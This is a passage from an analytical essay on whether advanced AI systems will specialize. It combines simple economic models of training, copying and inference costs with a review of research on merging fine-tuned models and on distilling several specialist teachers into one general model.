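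The critic agreed that copies could specialize after cloning, and thought that most of a thousand von Neumanns should do so rather than all try to master the whole of science. The other participant thought this was entirely possible but had no strong opinion about it. They still disagreed about timing. The critic expected retraining to significantly delay AIs' transformation of human society, and the other replied that a few years would make little difference but a few centuries would. Neither needed to settle whether specialization would last, because an AI workforce could transform society quickly with or without it.

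### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Advanced AIs need not specialize" can mean that the resources needed for learning no longer force AIs to specialize, or, more strongly, that specialization disappears. The weaker conclusion can be true without the stronger one, just as a person who speaks four languages may still work as a translator from only one.

The weak conclusion requires either that people can easily copy, obtain and combine AI skills, or that one AI can learn and keep every skill. It does not require any view about why humans specialize. The strong conclusion also requires that nothing else gives AIs a sufficient reason to differ. Patel's essay shows that someone can accept the weak conclusion without the strong one, since the AIs he describes easily copy and pool skills but still specialize. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* comes much closer to the strong conclusion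 and suggests that one universal intelligence may eventually absorb all the others.

Even the strong conclusion needs care, because specialization can refer to roles or to skills. One reader of that essay objected that an AI always needs context for a particular job, and that supplying the context turns it into a specialized AI. A reply in the same thread distinguishes between being told which job to do, which any worker needs, human or artificial, and having the experience that is crucial for the job. It predicts that a single machine will be able to hold the experience for nearly all human jobs and switch between them as needed. A thousand copies of such a machine could still take on a thousand different roles, but they would all have the same skills.

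Another reader expects a middle outcome, in which one model can learn any single job quickly but no model knows how to do all of them at once. This reader argues that new things worth knowing may appear at least as fast as models gain the capacity to learn them. In that case AIs could retrain easily whenever their work changed, but they would still know different things at any moment.

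## Copying: what happens when a skill is learned once and used many times

Premise 2 of the argument is that copying an AI's skill takes far fewer resources than learning it. This clearly holds for the weights themselves, which take weeks or months to train but which developers can copy in under a minute. Easy copying does not settle whether to specialize, though, because a company could use it to run either a thousand identical AIs skilled in both law and plumbing, or five hundred that specialize in law and five hundred that specialize in plumbing.

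### The two-skill example with a thousand copies

In the earlier example, each worker had 10,000 hours, and each of two skills took 2,000 hours to learn. Specialists made a third more than generalists because they had only one skill to learn. Now suppose the workers are 1,000 copies of an AI, each with 10,000 hours for work, and the owner trains the AI before copying it. Learning both skills still takes 4,000 hours, but only once, which is 4 hours per copy.

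Specializing would not save even those 4 hours. A company that wants separate legal and plumbing models has to train each for 2,000 hours, the same 4,000 in total. If one model can hold both skills without getting worse at either, each generalist copy makes 5,000 units of each good, and specialist copies also average 5,000 of each. Specializing then gains nothing, so any time specialists spend on coordination makes them less productive than generalists.

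Rosen's point about idle skills also matters much less when a skill can be copied. A surgeon who goes to law school and never practises law has wasted three years, but almost nothing is wasted when one copy of an AI system never uses its legal skill, because hundreds of other copies can use the same training.

The result changes if the two skills interfere with each other. Suppose that holding both makes a model worse at each by a fraction *x*. A generalist copy then makes 5,000 × (1 − *x*) units of each good. If each specialist copy spends *c* hours on coordination, specialists average (10,000 − *c*)/2 units of each. Specialists therefore make more whenever

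c < 10,000 × x.

| Loss from holding both skills | Units of each good per generalist copy | Coordination hours per specialist that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 4,950 | 100 |
| 5% | 4,750 | 500 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Human specialists in the original example could also spend up to 2,000 hours on coordination before they lost their advantage. Interference would have to reduce a model's output by a fifth to give AI specialists the same margin for coordination.

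The time it takes to learn a skill does not appear in the inequality. If each skill took 200,000 hours to learn, training would take 400 hours per copy for both generalists and specialists. The choice between them now depends on interference and coordination.

The value of *x* has to be found by experiment, for example by merging separately trained models and testing the result. It could even be negative, since some skills help each other. A model that knows economics, for instance, may be better at competition law. If *x* is negative, generalists would outperform specialists even if coordination took no effort.

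The coordination cost *c* includes only the extra work that comes from having different skills. Copies with the same skills still have to coordinate on any project too big for one of them. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell says that large projects are hard to divide among people who only faintly understand their own part in the whole. He suggests that AI could ease this problem by replacing several workers with a single integrated mind several times larger. That mind would need all the workers' skills, so interference could limit how much it helped.

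### Deeper skills

Many skills have no point at which learning is complete. Suppose that a worker's output per hour is the square root of the hours spent in training, *h*, so that four times the training doubles the output. A person with *T* hours in total has *T* − *h* left for work and makes

√h × (T − h).

One more hour of training adds (*T* − *h*)/(2√*h*) to output by making the remaining hours more productive, but subtracts √*h* by leaving one less hour for work. Output is highest when the two are equal, at *h* = *T*/3, so a person with 10,000 hours produces the most by spending about 3,333 of them learning.

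If *N* copies share the same training, they have *NT* hours between them and need to take the training out of that total only once. Together they make

√h × (NT − h),

which is highest at *h* = *NT*/3. For 1,000 copies, that is about 3.3 million hours of training. Each copy is then about 32 times as productive per hour as the person. One worker studying day and night would need 380 years for that much training, so the owner would have to spread it over many machines at once.

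Copying therefore makes far deeper skill worthwhile, but that doesn't mean each copy should have only one skill. If the workers need to make equal amounts of two goods, and one model can hold both skills without loss, the best result for each arrangement is as follows.

| | Units of each good per worker, generalists | Units of each good per worker, specialists | Gain from specializing |
|---|---|---|---|
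| People who each learn for themselves | 136,000 | 192,000 | 41% |
| 1,000 copies that share training | 4.3 million | 4.3 million | None |

A person who divides 3,333 hours of study between two skills learns each half as thoroughly as a specialist would. But among the copies, each skill gets about 1.7 million hours of training whether the two skills end up in one model or in two. Specializing therefore no longer saves learning time or provides the advantage of depth that drives specialization in Becker and Murphy's model.

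Depth favours specialists only if deep skills are harder to combine in one model than shallow ones. If a model lost 1% of its output by combining two shallow skills and 10% by combining two deep ones, specialists would produce more than the combined model only if coordination took less than 1% of their working time for shallow skills, or less than 10% for deep ones. It is plausible that deep skills are harder to combine if they need more of a model's weights, but this is a claim about neural networks and does not follow from skills being easy to copy.

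### Increasing returns from training once

The square-root example has increasing returns. Doubling the number of copies more than doubles output, because it also becomes worthwhile to train them better. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this argument more generally in *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They point out that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. No one could justify spending as much on training a single person as developers spend on training such a model.

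Their argument rests on two assumptions. One is that running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice the output. The other is that developers can trade training against running: a model with *x* times less training can produce the same output if it gets *x*^*c* times more computation when it runs. Write *I* for the computation spent on running and *h* for the computation spent on training. A developer could then cut training from *h* to a single unit and make up for it by raising running computation to *I* × *h*^*c*. With training fixed at one unit, output is proportional to running computation, so in general

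output is proportional to I × h^c.

In the square-root example, *c* is one half. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is 1, a developer who doubles the computation for both training and running a model gets four times the output. Human economies can also have increasing returns, because a larger economy can support more research, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI benefits from replication as well as innovation.

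They expect the trade-off to work only within limits, often a few orders of magnitude. Past some amount of training, a model no longer gets meaningfully better at a given task. An owner with computation left at that point would do better to run more copies or teach the model something else. Increasing returns can therefore lead to broader skills as well as deeper ones.

They also make it wasteful to learn the same thing twice. If *c* is 1 and two developers each use half of the available chips to train and run a model for the same task, together they produce half as much as one developer could with all the chips. Training the models for different tasks avoids some of this waste, and an owner who wants two specialist models can avoid more of it by building both from the same base model.

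### Expertise in every field, or one expert per field

Patel developed *What fully automated firms will look like* with Erdil and Besiroglu, so the essay is not independent support for their view. It makes two claims about how shared training would affect a workforce.

A firm could sensibly give its AIs ever-deeper expertise, because it can spread the cost over thousands of copies. Patel imagines AIs with "PhDs in every relevant field", decades of business case studies and close knowledge of every system the company uses. The square-root example supports this, provided that one model can hold all that knowledge. But such an AI would still be a generalist, though a much deeper one than any human.

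Patel also claims that the firm's distilled copies would be highly specialized. One might be a data centre operator with a deep understanding of every component in its cluster. Spreading the cost of training over many copies is not enough to show this, because it makes broad training cheaper per copy too. The claim also depends on Patel's suspicion that complex skills take up a lot of a model's weights.

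A larger model usually takes more computation to run, and every copy needs that extra computation. If a model with both skills needs 25% more computation per hour of work than a model with one, the chips that could run a specialist for 10,000 hours can run the generalist for only 8,000. This has the same effect as a 20% loss from interference.

If narrow models take less computation to run, the number of copies does affect how far to specialize. Suppose that distilling a plumbing model takes as much computation as 50,000 hours of a copy's work, and that each copy of the new model then saves 1,000 hours' worth. Distilling the model saves computation overall if the company runs more than 50 copies. A company with a million plumbing copies might go further and train separate models for boilers and drains. The number of copies limits specialization here, as the size of the market does in Smith's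 account. Patel is right that sharing the computation used in training across many copies can encourage specialization, but only if the narrower model works better or takes less computation to run.

How much cheaper it would be depends on the model's design. Many large models use only some of their weights to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, with about two arithmetic operations for each weight. A model that leaves most of its weights unused for each token can hold extra skills without doing much more arithmetic, though its chips still need enough memory to store all the weights.

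Each kind of cell in the body uses only part of the person's DNA, but nearly every cell carries a complete copy, apparently because storing the unused part takes few resources. Patel offers this as a reason to expect AIs to share most factual knowledge. If complex skills turned out to take as few resources to store, AI workers could likewise specialize in their roles while all carrying the same skills.

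### The cost of running each copy

Patel writes that once a firm has one engineer of the highest class, another copy "costs pennies". In the same essay, Patel suggests that Google could reasonably spend $100 billion a year on running an AI chief executive. These figures are compatible because copying an AI costs little compared with having it think at length. In Patel's account, the cost of filling a role becomes the cost of the computation the AI uses in it.

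Some of what a model can do depends on how long it reasons before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what would happen if developers relied more on longer reasoning and less on larger training runs. If a model needed 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

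The number of workers that a given set of chips can provide is therefore hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at a rate of roughly 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, so this output would be equivalent to about 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. By that measure, its output was equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and covered only tasks the AI could already do.

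Training can store some of this reasoning in the weights as a skill. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. During training, it searched through many possible continuations before each move. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves that this search had picked, and repeated the process with the improved network. The final program had an estimated Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, which is professional level. So a copy of the weights would have contained professional-level skill, but the rest of the program's strength required new computation for every move. Ord thought it was unclear whether repeating this cycle would work as well for language models.

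Running costs also fall quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that costs have fallen even faster since 2023, by about 13 times a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

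These figures may exaggerate the savings on ordinary work, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and can be brittle. The figures are also prices for a fixed level of ability, so a new ability may still be expensive when it first appears.

AI labour can still be good value when the bill is high. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a bigger job uses more computation even when an AI works just as efficiently, much as it would take a person more hours. AI labour becomes less competitive only if its cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same job.

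If generalist and specialist copies need the same amount of reasoning, running costs reduce the output of both equally, so they give no reason to prefer either. Specialists have an advantage if their training lets them immediately answer questions that a generalist has to work out. Suppose a general model can diagnose a faulty boiler but needs ten times as much computation as a plumbing model. A company that repairs many boilers could run the plumbing model or give the general model the same training. That training would remove the specialist's advantage unless it damaged the general model's other skills or made the model more expensive to run.

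The cost of running the best models also gives companies a reason to use several models of different sizes. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. A company would want to save the expensive model for work that needs it. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is also a general-purpose model, so the cheaper agents could be less capable without specializing in any field.

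## Merging: combining separately trained models by arithmetic on their weights

Whether a company should run generalist or specialist copies depends partly on *x*, the share of output lost when one model holds both skills. Premise 3 of the argument assumes that *x* is small even for skills that different models learned separately. Merging is the most direct test of that premise, because it needs only the finished models and none of the data they learned from. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), describes merging as a low-compute alternative to retraining a model or running several models side by side.

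### Averaging weights

If a weight has the values w_1 to w_N in N fine-tunes of one base model, its average value in the merged model is

w = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N) / N.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of image classifiers. They fine-tuned 72 copies of one model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights. The best of the 72 models classified 80.38% of the test photographs correctly. A plain average of all 72 scored slightly less, 79.97%. Another average reached 81.03%. They built it by adding models one at a time, starting with the best, and keeping each one only if accuracy on a separate set of photographs did not drop.

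Averaging the models' answers instead of their weights gave 81.19%, but this requires running every model on every photograph. The idealized predictor that supports premise 3 in theory has the same drawback. A merged model takes no more computation to run than one of the original models.

However, all 72 models had learned the same task. The result is evidence that averaging can smooth out accidental differences between training runs, which is easier than combining different skills.

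### Adding up what each model learned

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, merged models that had learned different things. They subtracted the base model's weights from each fine-tune's weights, which left a list of the changes that fine-tuning had made. They then added up the changes from all the fine-tunes, multiplied the total by a scaling factor λ, and added the result to the base model. If w_0 is the value of a weight in the base model, its merged value is

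w = w_0 + λ × [(w_1 − w_0) + (w_2 − w_0) + … + (w_N − w_0)].

When λ is 1/N, this is the same as averaging. A larger λ keeps more of each change, and the researchers chose λ by testing the merged model on examples they had set aside.

The eight tasks included recognizing car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite pictures. Merged models kept, on average, 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy when two were combined, and 91.2% in the best merge of all eight.

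Ilharco and his co-authors suspect that merging works because different tasks mostly change the weights in unrelated directions. Suppose a model has only two weights, and one fine-tune raises the first by 0.4 while another lowers the second by 0.2. Adding the changes with λ = 1 preserves both in full, while averaging would halve them. Real fine-tunes change huge numbers of weights, but the researchers found that the directions of change were usually close to perpendicular, as in this example. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as reading digits and reading traffic signs.

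How a specialist was trained also affects how well it merges. Raising the learning rate lowered the accuracy of individual fine-tuned models gradually, but that of merged models much faster. Two specialists that do equally well on their own may therefore not merge equally well.

### When two models change the same weight

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model. Fine-tune A raises it to 1.4 and fine-tune B lowers it to 0.8, so the changes are +0.4 and −0.2. Averaging the two models gives 1.1, which preserves only a quarter of A's increase and raises a weight that B had lowered.

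Averaging also shrinks changes to weights that matter to only one model. If A is one of eight fine-tuned models and raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.4 while the other seven leave it at 1.0, the average is 1.05. Seven-eighths of A's change is lost, even though no other model depended on the weight staying at 1.0.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a way to handle both problems:

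1. Trim each fine-tune's changes by keeping the largest 20% and resetting the rest to zero. In a test on eleven specialists, this hardly affected their performance.
2. For each weight, add up the changes that are left. If the total is positive, the merged weight will go up, and if it is negative, the weight will go down.
3. Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction, and ignore the zeros and the changes that go the other way.

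If *k* changes, d_1 to d_k, go in the chosen direction, the merged weight is

w = w_0 + λ × (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k) / k.

If both changes in the example survive trimming, they add up to +0.2, so the weight goes up and only A's change counts towards the average.

| Method | Calculation | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (1.4 + 0.8) / 2 | 1.1 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 | 1.2 |
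| TIES, λ = 1 | 1.0 + 0.4 | 1.4 |

TIES keeps the exact weight A learned and discards B's change. This is a good tradeoff if B's skill hardly depends on that weight, but TIES chooses based on the size of the changes and does not measure that dependence.

The researchers compared the methods on seven language tasks and eight image tasks, with a smaller and a larger model for each. They also trained a single model on the data for all the tasks at once (joint training). The scores are average percentages.

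| | Language, smaller | Language, larger | Images, smaller | Images, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Joint training | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| Averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |

TIES was the best of these merging methods in every column, but it still scored 8 to 17 points below the specialists. Joint training came within two points of the specialists each time. The jointly trained models were no larger than the merged ones, so limited model size, which can also cause interference, cannot explain most of the loss here.

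Another of their experiments suggests that much of the problem lies in choosing whether each weight should move up or down. On eleven language tasks, using a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, the specialists averaged 71.4 and a TIES merge of them averaged 66.4. The researchers then trained one model jointly on all the tasks and copied only the directions of its changes into the merge, which raised the merge's score to 72.0, close to the joint model's 73.1. The specialists' changes could therefore be combined in a way that preserved their skills, but finding that combination took the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid.

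### Why merging needs a common ancestor

All of these merges combined fine-tunes of the same base model. Networks trained separately from the start are much harder to merge, because they can store the same skill in incompatible arrangements of weights.

A tiny network could score pictures of fruit by subtracting roundness from redness. Its first unit measures redness and has an output weight of +1, and its second measures roundness and has an output weight of −1. Another network with the two units swapped, along with their output weights, gives each picture the same score as the first does. But if the two networks' weights are averaged, each unit measures an equal mix of redness and roundness and has an output weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network gives every picture a score of zero.

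Ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and large networks have thousands of units in a layer, so two networks trained separately are very unlikely to end up with the same order. Fine-tunes of one base model avoid this problem because each unit starts with the same function in all of them.

Yadav and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which averaging two networks could preserve accuracy if the networks had shared part of their training, but could cause a catastrophic drop if they had shared none of it.

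Several groups have tried to fix this by matching up the units before averaging. In the fruit example, swapping the second network's units back makes the two networks identical, so averaging them does no harm. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and co-authors conjectured that the right reordering would generally let people average two networks without loss, if the networks had the same design and training data. Later researchers developed methods for finding such reorderings, and Ilharco and colleagues called this work promising.

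It would still leave most of the problem unsolved. The conjecture is about networks trained on the same data, but a network that learned law and one that learned plumbing would have been trained on different data. Reordering also cannot match up the units if one network measures redness with a single unit and the other uses twenty. And if two networks have different designs, many of their weights have no counterparts to average with. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that concepts formed separately by different AIs would not transfer between them, and for direct merging this has largely been right.

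Researchers usually merge large language models that were built from the same base model, so their successes do not show that anyone could merge the leading models of two rival companies.

### Larger models and more specialists

The models in the table of TIES results have fewer than a billion weights each. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), Yadav, Vu and colleagues tested merging on versions of Google's PaLM-2 language model with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned each version separately for eight kinds of task, such as summarizing articles and answering multiple-choice questions, then merged two, four, six or eight of the resulting specialists. They made 384 merges and compared each merged model's score on a task with that of the specialist in that task.

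Larger models merged better, with few exceptions, and the choice of method mattered less for them. With the largest models, plain averaging did about as well as TIES, provided the researchers had trained the base model to follow written instructions before making the specialists.

That extra training had a large effect. When the researchers merged two specialists built on the ordinary base model with 8 billion weights, the merged model reached 66% of the specialists' performance, and when they merged eight, it reached 39%. With the instruction-trained base model, the figures were 91% and 86%.

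Yadav and colleagues suggest that learning to follow instructions separates skills more cleanly within the weights. But a base model that follows instructions can probably already do part of each task, which leaves less for merging to destroy. High percentages in merging studies can therefore hide how much of the specialist's learning was lost. If a base model scores 80 on a test, a specialist 90 and the merged model 85, the merged model has 94% of the specialist's score but only half of the specialist's 10-point gain.

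On tasks that none of the specialists had trained for, however, merges of more than six large instruction-trained specialists did better than a model trained jointly on all eight kinds of task. A company that expects to use its AI for many unfamiliar tasks might accept slightly worse performance on familiar ones in return.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that larger models are easier to merge. With nine specialists in different fields, the merged model's average prediction error was 42% lower at 32 billion weights than at half a billion. Part of that drop occurs because larger models make fewer errors even without merging. The paper finds that merging five specialists provides about 85% of the possible improvement, and merging six provides about 90%.

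Adding specialists improves a merge in some studies and damages it in others because the studies measure different things. Each new specialist adds a skill but tends to weaken the merged model a little at what it could already do. If a test covers eight tasks, a merge of two specialists may be excellent at two of them and poor at six, while a merge of eight specialists is fairly good at all of them. The average score rises even though the first two skills have become worse.

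Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, offer a mathematical explanation of why the gains run out. They treat the changes in each specialist's weights as random numbers with variance σ², a measure of how widely the numbers spread around zero, and assume that the changes in any two specialists have a correlation of ρ. If someone averages *n* specialists, the variance of the merged changes is

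σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.2, the variance drops from 1 to 0.6 with two specialists, to 0.33 with six and to 0.28 with ten, and it never drops below 0.2. Each new specialist reduces the variance by less than the last. The more alike the specialists are, the sooner these reductions become small.

This explains well why averaging away noise has diminishing returns. It is less convincing as an account of combining skills, because the formula does not separate noise from skill. Averaging can also shrink a weight change that only one specialist needs, which lowers the variance in the same way but makes the merged model worse.

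Their experiments support the claim that the gains level off. The researchers merged between two and ten specialists, using two methods that search for good combinations. With one method, the score on a mathematics test rose from 10.1 with two specialists to 16.2 with four, then fell to 15.0 with ten. Scores varied by about a point from run to run, so the extra specialists clearly stopped helping, but it is much less clear that they did harm.

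Related skills sometimes helped each other, making *x* negative. On one chemistry test, a single specialist scored 58.5, while a merge of specialists in physics, chemistry and biology scored 61.8.

### Merging models found in the wild

Researchers usually train the specialists for these experiments themselves and give each a clearly separate task. The argument about transferable skills concerns a messier case, in which an AI picks up useful skills from whatever other AIs have learned.

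Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) come closer to that situation in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They collected twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Different people had made these fine-tunes for different purposes, some of them overlapping or conflicting. The researchers merged random selections using six methods and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

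On average, the fine-tunes scored 1.1 points below their own base models. Merging all twelve with task arithmetic produced models that scored about one point above the base models. TIES gained only 0.1 points. Two newer methods, designed to keep specialists from interfering with each other, lowered scores by 2.4 and 5.4 points. Hitit and colleagues think these methods rely on each specialist having a distinct task, so that its weight changes form a clear pattern.

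The benchmarks measured general ability, so they could have missed some special skills that a merged model picked up from the fine-tunes. Still, a gain of one point is small for a procedure that combines twelve models. For three of the four base models, the merge of all twelve scored higher than the best single fine-tune, but for the fourth it scored slightly lower. So far, an AI developer cannot download a dozen models and expect to merge them into one with the best of each.

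### Merging in a commercial product

Merging works much better when a developer plans for it. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere built a language model with 111 billion weights for business customers. Cohere first trained a general model to follow instructions. Separate teams then made six specialists from it: code, mathematics, safety, languages other than English, answering from supplied documents, and general work with long texts. Cohere merged the six, trained six more specialists from the result, and merged those too.

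Cohere took a weighted average of the specialists' parameters. It chose the proportions by trial and error, guided by about 500 measurements of the models' abilities. It also tried more complex methods but found no significant improvement. On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists. The great majority of scores were within 2.5%, and a few went up. Scores fell most on code and least on general ability and answering from documents. A small amount of further training then brought many scores up to the specialists' level or higher.

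The specialists were unusually easy to merge because Cohere had trained them to be. When the company left one specialist at a time out of the merge, it found that some were damaging others, and that even small differences in the formatting of their training data could be responsible. It therefore included some material from other fields in each specialist's training. Cohere concluded that keeping the specialists consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible. The 1.8% loss therefore does not include whatever the specialists gave up to stay compatible.

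Cohere merged models largely because merging let each team choose its own data and methods and work at its own pace, without having to agree on one training run. Both the teams and their models could specialize during development, while customers still received a single general-purpose model.

### Merging compared with joint training

A developer who has all the specialists' training data can train a single model on it. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares this with merging, using a model that makes decisions instead of writing text. It measures how much of the specialists' improvement over the base model remains, so merging gets no credit for what the base model could already do.

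Joint training achieved 120% of the gains of four specialists. It could exceed 100% because the joint model learned from all four sets of data, while each specialist saw only its own. A TIES merge achieved 64%, the best result among merges that did not damage the model's general accuracy and were not tuned on the test questions. The estimates are rough, with a 95% range for joint training of 104% to 162%, but joint training beat the merge by at least 40 percentage points even at the low end of the range for that gap. Averaging the specialists' answers also fell short of joint training.

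Cohere does not report a similar comparison for Command A. Joint training would have been harder to organize, but Cohere's results don't show whether it would have produced a better model.

### Which skills survive

Specialists made from a strong, shared base model merge best, particularly if their fields are related or their developers have kept their training consistent. It is harder to predict which individual skills a merge will lose. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) gives scores for merges of seven language specialists, four of which appear here.

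| Task | Base model | Specialist | Task arithmetic | TIES | Twin-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting paraphrases in news | 31.4 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 43.4 | 76.7 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 63.2 | 89.6 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 89.5 |
| Judging the tone of film reviews | 50.9 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 52.7 | 65.3 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 64.3 |

In the first two tasks, the model has to determine whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. TIES kept most of the specialist's skill in the second but lost most of it in the first. In the last task, both task arithmetic and TIES left the model worse than it was before training. Averaged over all seven tasks, the specialists scored 82.0, task arithmetic 69.7 and TIES 64.8.

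Twin-Merging did far better, averaging 80.6, because it combines a shared model with compressed versions of what each specialist learned and varies the mix for each input, instead of using one fixed set of weights. This satisfies premise 3, which requires only that the skills come together in one system. But the system keeps some specialization inside it and has to identify which skill a job needs.

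In the earlier example, specialist copies do better if each spends fewer than 10,000 × *x* hours on coordination. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to output, but Cohere's 1.8% loss would put that limit at 180 hours. The 14% loss in the merge of eight PaLM-2 specialists would put it at 1,400 hours, high enough to make specialists worthwhile in many kinds of work. Merging models with no common ancestor may destroy nearly everything they learned, in which case specialists would do far better.

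Premise 3 therefore holds for direct merging of closely related models, usually with a loss of between 2% and 15% of the specialists' scores when the base model is large and already follows instructions. It fails for models trained independently from the start. The small losses from joint training suggest that much of the damage from merging comes from the weight arithmetic, and that one network can often hold all the skills if it learns them together.

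## Pooled learning: training one model on what many specialists have learned

Joint training loses much less than merging does, but it gets harder as the number of fields grows. NVIDIA ran into this problem when training its Nemotron language models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful kinds of attempt at a task more likely. As NVIDIA added more kinds of task, each one made up a smaller share of every training step and had less effect on the weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA solved this by training more than ten specialists separately and then distilling them all into one general model.

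Several other laboratories adopted much the same recipe in 2025 and 2026. Their results test premise 3 better than most merging experiments do, because the specialists are large, the fields are useful, and the laboratories release the combined model.

### Training specialists and combining them

The Chinese company DeepSeek used an early form of the recipe, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes:

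1. Make a separate fine-tune of one base model for each field. DeepSeek's fields included mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps.
2. Train each specialist further in its own field by reinforcement learning.
3. Have each specialist write answers to problems in its field.
4. Train one general model on all of these answers.
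5. Continue with reinforcement learning on many fields at once.

By DeepSeek's account, the general model was "only marginally below" the specialists after the fourth step, and the fifth effectively closed the gap.

However, a student that learns only from a teacher's finished answers sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher rarely makes them. Similarly, someone who learns to drive by watching a driver who never drifts out of the lane doesn't see how to steer back.

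Xiaomi used a different method for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, as the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains. The student writes its own answer, and the specialist in that field scores every token of it. Researchers call this on-policy distillation. Suppose the student gave a probability of *p* to the token it wrote, and the teacher would have given that token a probability of *q* at the same point. The training signal for the token is

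log₂(q/p).

(The choice of base only changes the scale.) Training makes the student more likely to write that token in that situation if the signal is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

For example, a student solving an equation might give a 60% probability to adding a number to both sides and 40% to subtracting it, where the mathematics teacher would give 20% and 80%. If the student adds, the signal is log₂(0.2/0.6), or about −1.6. If it subtracts, the signal is log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1. Over many attempts, training therefore moves the student towards the teacher's 20% and 80%. A standard measure of how far apart they are at this point is

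D = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.55 bits,

which drops to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

The teacher's scores carry much more information than ordinary reinforcement learning usually provides. A long mathematical answer may otherwise only be marked right or wrong, while a teacher scores each of its thousands of tokens. Xiaomi used both by default, adding a reward for the quality of the whole answer to the teacher's scores. Because of that reward, a student can learn to do better than its teacher.

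DeepSeek switched to this method for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces when there are N teachers:

L = w_1 × D_1 + w_2 × D_2 + … + w_N × D_N.

Each *D* is the gap between the student and one teacher, and each *w* is the importance of that teacher's field. In practice, the student learns from the mathematics teacher on mathematics problems and from the coding teacher on coding problems. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers.

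The laboratories disagree about how many tokens to compare. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because scoring only the token the student wrote made training noisy and often unstable. NVIDIA tried comparing many tokens at once and got worse results on some agent tasks.

### How close the student comes to its teachers

Xiaomi tested MiMo-V2-Flash on twelve benchmarks. On five, no specialist did better than the student had before distillation, so those results show little about combining skills. On the other seven, a separately trained teacher was the best model.

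| Task | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Programming problems | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Customer service with tools | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Finding obscure facts on the web | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

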